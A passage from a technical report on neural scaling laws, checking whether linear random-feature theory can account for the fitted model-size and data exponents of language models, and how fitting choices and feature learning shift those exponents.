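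### Running the model backwards

None of these papers tests its exponents against the linear theory, so the arithmetic below is this report's own. For a above 1, an approximation error that falls with an exponent below 1 must have a1 = b − 1, so b = 1 + a1. With noisy labels, no training method can achieve a data exponent above (b − 1)/b for such targets. The largest possible data exponent is therefore

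a1/(1 + a1)

Next-word prediction has noisy labels, because the preceding text rarely determines the next word.

If M stands for layer width instead of parameter count, 2·a1 replaces a1 in the formulas, because the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width.

| Runs | a1 | a2 | Largest a2 if M is parameters | Largest a2 if M is layer width | a and b if M is layer width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
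| Farseer, 2026 fit | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 2.3 and 1.5 |
| Videau and colleagues' own runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 2.2 and 1.7 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 fit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 2.4 and 1.7 |
| The same study, 2026 refit | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.9 and 1.7 |

If M is the number of parameters, all four data exponents are too large by 0.03 to 0.11. If M is the layer width, all four are possible, and b is below a for each, so one pass at a constant stepsize would produce them.

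The theory supports interpreting M as the number of parameters rather than layer width. M counts trainable coefficients, and in a linearised network every parameter is a coefficient with its own feature. Layer width would be the right count if only the last layer were trained. The 1/width correction of Bahri and colleagues describes how a loss approaches its plateau, and does not imply that a network has only as many useful features as its layers have units.

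The fits would also be possible under the weaker assumption that P parameters are worth fewer than P random features. This may be true because the gradient of a weight is the product of a forward signal and a backward signal, which makes a network's features less independent than random ones. If the useful number of features grows as P^s, the four fits are possible for s up to 0.86, 0.76, 0.87 and 0.60, respectively. If that number is proportional to layer width, s = 0.5. None of the fitting studies measured s.

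The layer-width reading requires a spectral exponent between 1.9 and 2.4, but the image spectra described earlier had exponents between about 1.1 and 1.4. It also does not fit the AdamW runs in the optimiser comparison mentioned earlier. Those runs had exponents of 0.156 and 0.280, but the largest data exponent that layer width allows for them is 0.24.

If we ignore label noise, the parameter reading gives *a* = 1.1 to 1.2 for the first three fits, which is close to the exponents of the measured spectra. It still fails for the refit, where *a* would be 0.95, making the input variance infinite.

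### How the constant and the choice of runs shift the exponents

These conclusions depend on exponents that are themselves uncertain, partly because the fit has to estimate R* at the same time. Suppose that the loss above the true R* is r and falls as a power law with exponent p. If the fitted R* is too high by ε, the measured slope becomes

p·r/(r − ε)

The distortion grows with scale, because r shrinks while ε stays the same. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, r is 0.89 for a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and 0.25 for one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Overestimating R* by 0.1 makes the slope 13% too steep for the small model and 68% too steep for the large one. Underestimating it by 0.1 makes the slope 10% and 29% too shallow, respectively.

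Leaving R* out has a larger effect. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia language models, each trained on 300 billion tokens, omitting the constant nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger.

How researchers count parameters matters in a similar way. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, added a constant to every parameter count in Hoffmann and colleagues' data and refitted the law. Including or excluding a network's embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token, has a comparable effect. As the constant went from −40 million to +40 million, a1 rose from 0.20 to 0.48 and R* from 1.57 to 1.90, while a2 showed no trend. Adding 40 million to the count nearly doubles the local slope for the smallest model, which has 42 million parameters,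 but hardly changes it for a model with 15 billion. With a2 at 0.37, the layer-width reading would fail at the low end of the a1 range and hold at the high end.

The choice of runs can reverse the result of the test. Videau and colleagues refitted the same law to the edges of each grid that take less compute: small models with varying amounts of data, and models of varying size with little data. On Farseer, a1 rose from 0.27 to 0.39, while a2 stayed at 0.24. If M is the number of parameters, the largest data exponent allowed is then 0.28, so this fit passes the test.

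They also argue that the three-term law has the wrong shape. In that law, extra data lower the loss by the same amount for every model size. In the Farseer runs, extra data helped larger models more. Videau and colleagues therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

R* + (A·M^(−α) + B·N^(−β))^k

On the two grids, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. On their own grid, the error in predicting the largest runs fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The fitted R* also fell, from 1.75 to 1.14 on their grid and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. They do not take an R* of 0.03 as evidence that the loss has no floor, because their runs stop long before the loss levels off and the data cannot distinguish a slowly decaying term from a constant.

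In this law, the model-size exponent is k·α when data is unlimited, and the data exponent is k·β when model size is unlimited. On the full grids, k·α and k·β are 0.13 and 0.16 for Farseer and 0.23 and 0.20 for the other runs. Both pairs still exceed the limit that applies if M is the number of parameters and still satisfy the one that applies if M is layer width. But the implied b falls to 1.26 for Farseer and 1.45 for the other runs.

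The coupling itself does not contradict the linear theory, whose bounds hold only up to constant factors. For example, the formula

σ² + (1/M + (γN)^(−1/a))^(b−1)

agrees with those bounds for b below a, and has the same shape as Videau and colleagues' law. When b is below 2, extra data help a wider student more, as in the measurements. The inner exponents are less encouraging. The formula has an inner exponent of 1 for M, but the fits gave 0.32 and 0.73.

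### What cross-entropy changes

Language models minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. If the true probabilities of the possible next words are p_j and the model assigns q_j, the expected cross-entropy exceeds the entropy of the text by

sum of p_j·ln(p_j/q_j) ≈ ½·sum of (q_j − p_j)²/p_j

When every q_j is close to p_j, the excess cross-entropy is approximately a squared error weighted by 1/p_j, so an error of the same size adds much more loss for a rare word than for a common one. For a yes-or-no event with probability 0.01, predicting 0.001 gives a squared error of 0.00008 and an excess cross-entropy of 0.014. The approximation gives 0.004, so it is poor for an error this large.

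The weights change which directions count as strong, so a and b must describe the weighted features rather than the raw ones. For given values of a and b, the law can keep the same form, as the sketched cross-entropy models mentioned at the beginning show for the approximation error. Cross-entropy also fixes the amount of noise, because the label of a yes-or-no event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is zero only if the outcome is certain. The limit on the data exponent should therefore apply near the best predictor, although the theorem behind it covers squared error.

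The two losses give the same exponent in a simple problem that Barkeshli and colleagues consider, a sequence in which each token depends only on the previous one. The excess error of a learner that counts pairs of tokens falls as 1/N under either loss. Cross-entropy has a different constant, the entropy of the sequence.

They then trained two-layer transformers with cross-entropy loss on random walks over a random graph with about 8,000 nodes. Neither the walks nor the graph contains a power law, but the loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The power laws fitted about 7 times better than exponential curves as the model grew and 24 times better as the data grew. They conclude that scaling laws do not require a power law in the data.

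This result weakens the argument that the scaling laws of language models must come from power laws in text. It is weaker evidence against the linear theory, because that theory needs a power law in the spectrum of the network's features, a spectrum that Barkeshli and colleagues did not measure. Bahri and colleagues derive an exponent near 1 for the approach to a plateau without power-law data, but the data exponent of 0.75 has no such explanation.

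They also trained two-layer transformers on text generated by increasingly complex models, from one that uses only the previous word to small transformers. The parameter exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.50, while the data exponent stayed close to 0.5. In the linear model, with M as the number of parameters, the ratio of the two exponents is a, so a would have to fall from 1.8 to 1.1, and b − 1 would have to fall in proportion. The theory permits this but does not explain why a and b should move together.

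### Predicting an exponent from a measured spectrum

A stronger test is to measure the spectrum first and then use it to predict the loss. The cleanest example is the work on handwritten digits described earlier, in which Bahri and colleagues predicted the exponents for both width and data from one measured number, the decay rate of the spectrum, with no other parameters to adjust.

However, only the inputs were real, and random linear teachers generated the labels. The test therefore confirms the formula for computing loss from the spectrum but does not show whether it holds for real targets. Spigler and colleagues used real labels in their kernel experiments, and their predicted exponents were slightly below the measured ones.

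Defilippis and colleagues also compared their formula for the test risk with results on real and synthetic data. For real data, the eigenvalues and target coefficients in the formula have to be estimated from a finite sample. The formula works for any spectrum, so a match supports the theory of fixed features but doesn't show that the spectrum or the loss follows a power law. They also tested a trained network, whose features are learned rather than drawn at random.

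For networks that train all their layers, the neural tangent kernel measures how similar the network's gradients are for two inputs. Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, measured this kernel in networks trained with cross-entropy on three standard image datasets. The loss fell with an exponent of about 0.5 both when they increased the width with a small dataset and when they increased the amount of data with a small network. Bahri and colleagues had predicted and measured an exponent of 1 in both cases. Nikolaou and colleagues could not reproduce that value, and suggest that different learning rates and initialisations may be the reason.

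The kernels also behaved differently in the two cases. The effective rank of a kernel is roughly the number of directions that share its total strength, so a kernel with ten equal eigenvalues has an effective rank of 10. This rank rose as the networks widened and fell as the dataset grew. Two scaling curves with the same slope can therefore come from different changes inside the network, so inferring a spectrum from an exponent is risky.

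Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) found that larger Llama-style models learned weaker directions, which supports the linear account qualitatively. The spectral position of small models stopped falling while training continued, which resembles a student that has run out of directions. The ordering by size also held in image models with a parameterisation that keeps the strength of feature learning constant as width grows. But neither of these two studies predicts a loss exponent from a spectrum, so the tests on language models are less direct than the one on handwritten digits.

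### What fixed features miss

Real networks change their features during training, and this can change the exponents. Bahri and colleagues found that features from trained networks scale noticeably better than random ones. In Nikolaou and colleagues' Llama experiments, a last layer trained on pretrained features reached weaker directions than one trained on random features. When all layers trained, the outputs became more sensitive to the parameters, offsetting about a factor of ten of the fall in spectral position. With frozen random features, the sensitivity stayed constant.

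*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the sketched model to include this effect. Its student predicts by applying M coefficients to a matrix of features. The matrix starts as a random sketch but now also trains, at a speed set by a number g. If the matrix could change freely, even a student with a single feature could learn the whole target, and there would be no scaling law in width. The model therefore passes the matrix's updates through the initial sketch, so the student can strengthen or weaken its original features but cannot leave their span.

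For a very wide student, we can work out the new exponent in a few steps. Write p = (b − 1)/a for the data exponent with fixed features, and suppose the loss with learned features falls as t^(−q), where t is the number of steps. While the target is not yet learned, the kernel grows as t^(1−q), which acts like additional training time:

effective time ≈ t + g·t^(2−q)

If q is below 1, the second term eventually dominates, and the student has learned about t^((2−q)/a) directions. The signal beyond those directions is of order t^(−p(2−q)). This must equal t^(−q), so

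q = 2p/(1 + p)

This exponent exceeds p when p is below 1 (b < a + 1), which is when the target lies outside the initial kernel's function space. For easier targets, the kernel's growth improves only the constant, and the exponent stays at p. Bordelon and colleagues regard the hard targets as more typical of real data.

For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.4. With all constants set to 1, after 10,000 steps the student has learned about 1,600 directions instead of 100, and the loss is 0.025 instead of 0.1. For g = 0.1, the faster law dominates after about 50 steps. The span of the features has not changed, so the approximation error still falls as M^(−0.5). The best N therefore grows as M^1.25 instead of M², and halving the loss takes about 23 times the compute instead of 64 times.

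The teacher in this model has no label noise. With noisy labels, the best possible data exponent in the example would be 0.33, so a student that uses a fixed number of new examples per step could not maintain a rate of 0.4.

Experiments with real networks agree with the new exponent in most cases. In the most controlled experiment, the inputs were points on a circle, and the target was a sum of cosine waves whose amplitudes fell as a power of the frequency. The cosines are the eigenfunctions of the initial kernel, so the experimenters could set b through the target and a through the activation function, with a = 2 for ReLU and a = 4 for its square. Networks of depth 4 and width 512, trained on fresh data, followed the predicted exponents for both easy and hard targets.

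On a million synthetic images of handwritten digits, the predicted exponent again matched. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-5M followed the prediction at first, then improved faster, especially when their features changed strongly. Bordelon and colleagues suggest this might be because the networks learn features outside the span of the original ones, which their model does not allow.

The theory also predicts that if one architecture has a better fixed-feature exponent than another, it will still be better when both learn features. If so, engineers could use initial kernels to screen architectures with little compute. The authors say this prediction needs more testing.

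Results for shallow transformers fit this picture less well. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on web text with a standard parameterisation, the average exponents were 0.35 for parameters and 0.51 for data. With a parameterisation designed to keep features changing in wide networks, the parameter exponent rose to about 0.5 and the data exponent stayed near 0.5. The model of Bordelon and colleagues predicts the reverse, that the data exponent improves and the model-size exponent stays the same. The two sets of runs also differed in batch size and context length, so the parameterisation may not be the only cause of the change.

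Another line of theory does not use a kernel spectrum. If a network has to learn many separate tasks whose importance follows a power law, the loss also follows a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues attribute this argument to Michaud and colleagues (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2025). The network builds new features for each task, and the exponent comes from the distribution of the tasks.

Feature learning may matter less in very wide networks. In 2025 experiments, Nikolaou and colleagues estimated that the largest width at which feature learning still dominates is less than a tenth of typical language-model widths. If the estimate carried over to language models, they would behave more as the fixed-feature theory predicts. But the experiments used image networks with a standard initialisation, under which feature learning disappears as width grows. With some other parameterisations, features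 continue to change at any width.

### The case for and the case against

The best evidence for the linear models comes from experiments in which nobody fitted a or b to the loss. On the handwritten digits, the spectrum predicted the exponents for both width and data. On the circle, the initial kernel and the target determined the rate even for networks that learned features, once the theory included the change in the kernel. The linear account also explains why scaling laws persist in extremely wide networks, which Kramp and colleagues give as a reason for studying regression. A theory in which power laws came only from new features could not easily explain this.

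For language models, the evidence is much weaker, because the comparison fits two unknown exponents to two measured slopes. If M means layer width and a1 is 0.34, any data exponent up to 0.40 corresponds to some permitted a. A match within that range therefore only rules out absurd slopes.

Several incompatible explanations also give the same slopes. Three of them reproduce Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 exactly. If M is the number of parameters and the labels are noiseless, the fit needs a = 1.2 and b = 1.34. If M is the layer width, it needs a = 2.4 and b = 1.68. If M is the number of parameters, the labels are noiseless and the features are learned, it needs a = 2.1 and b = 1.34. The spectrum's decay exponent, a, therefore differs by up to a factor of two among the three.

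If the first two terms of the law balance at fixed compute, the loss above R* falls as a power of compute with exponent a1·a2/(a1 + a2). This exponent follows from the other two, so it is not a third measurement. Barkeshli and colleagues' refit gives 0.178 by this formula, and a neural network fitted to the same losses gave 0.16. The two fits therefore describe the runs similarly, but their agreement does not constrain a or b any further.

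A test that could refute the linear account would measure a and b on a language model's kernel and use them to predict the slopes before comparing the predictions with the fitted slopes. The model would have to be small enough for researchers to compute its kernel and large enough to follow the scaling law. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the main features of language-model scaling, including the roughly equal growth of parameters and data, with two-layer transformers that read 100 tokens at a time. Models of that size would be a reasonable place to start.
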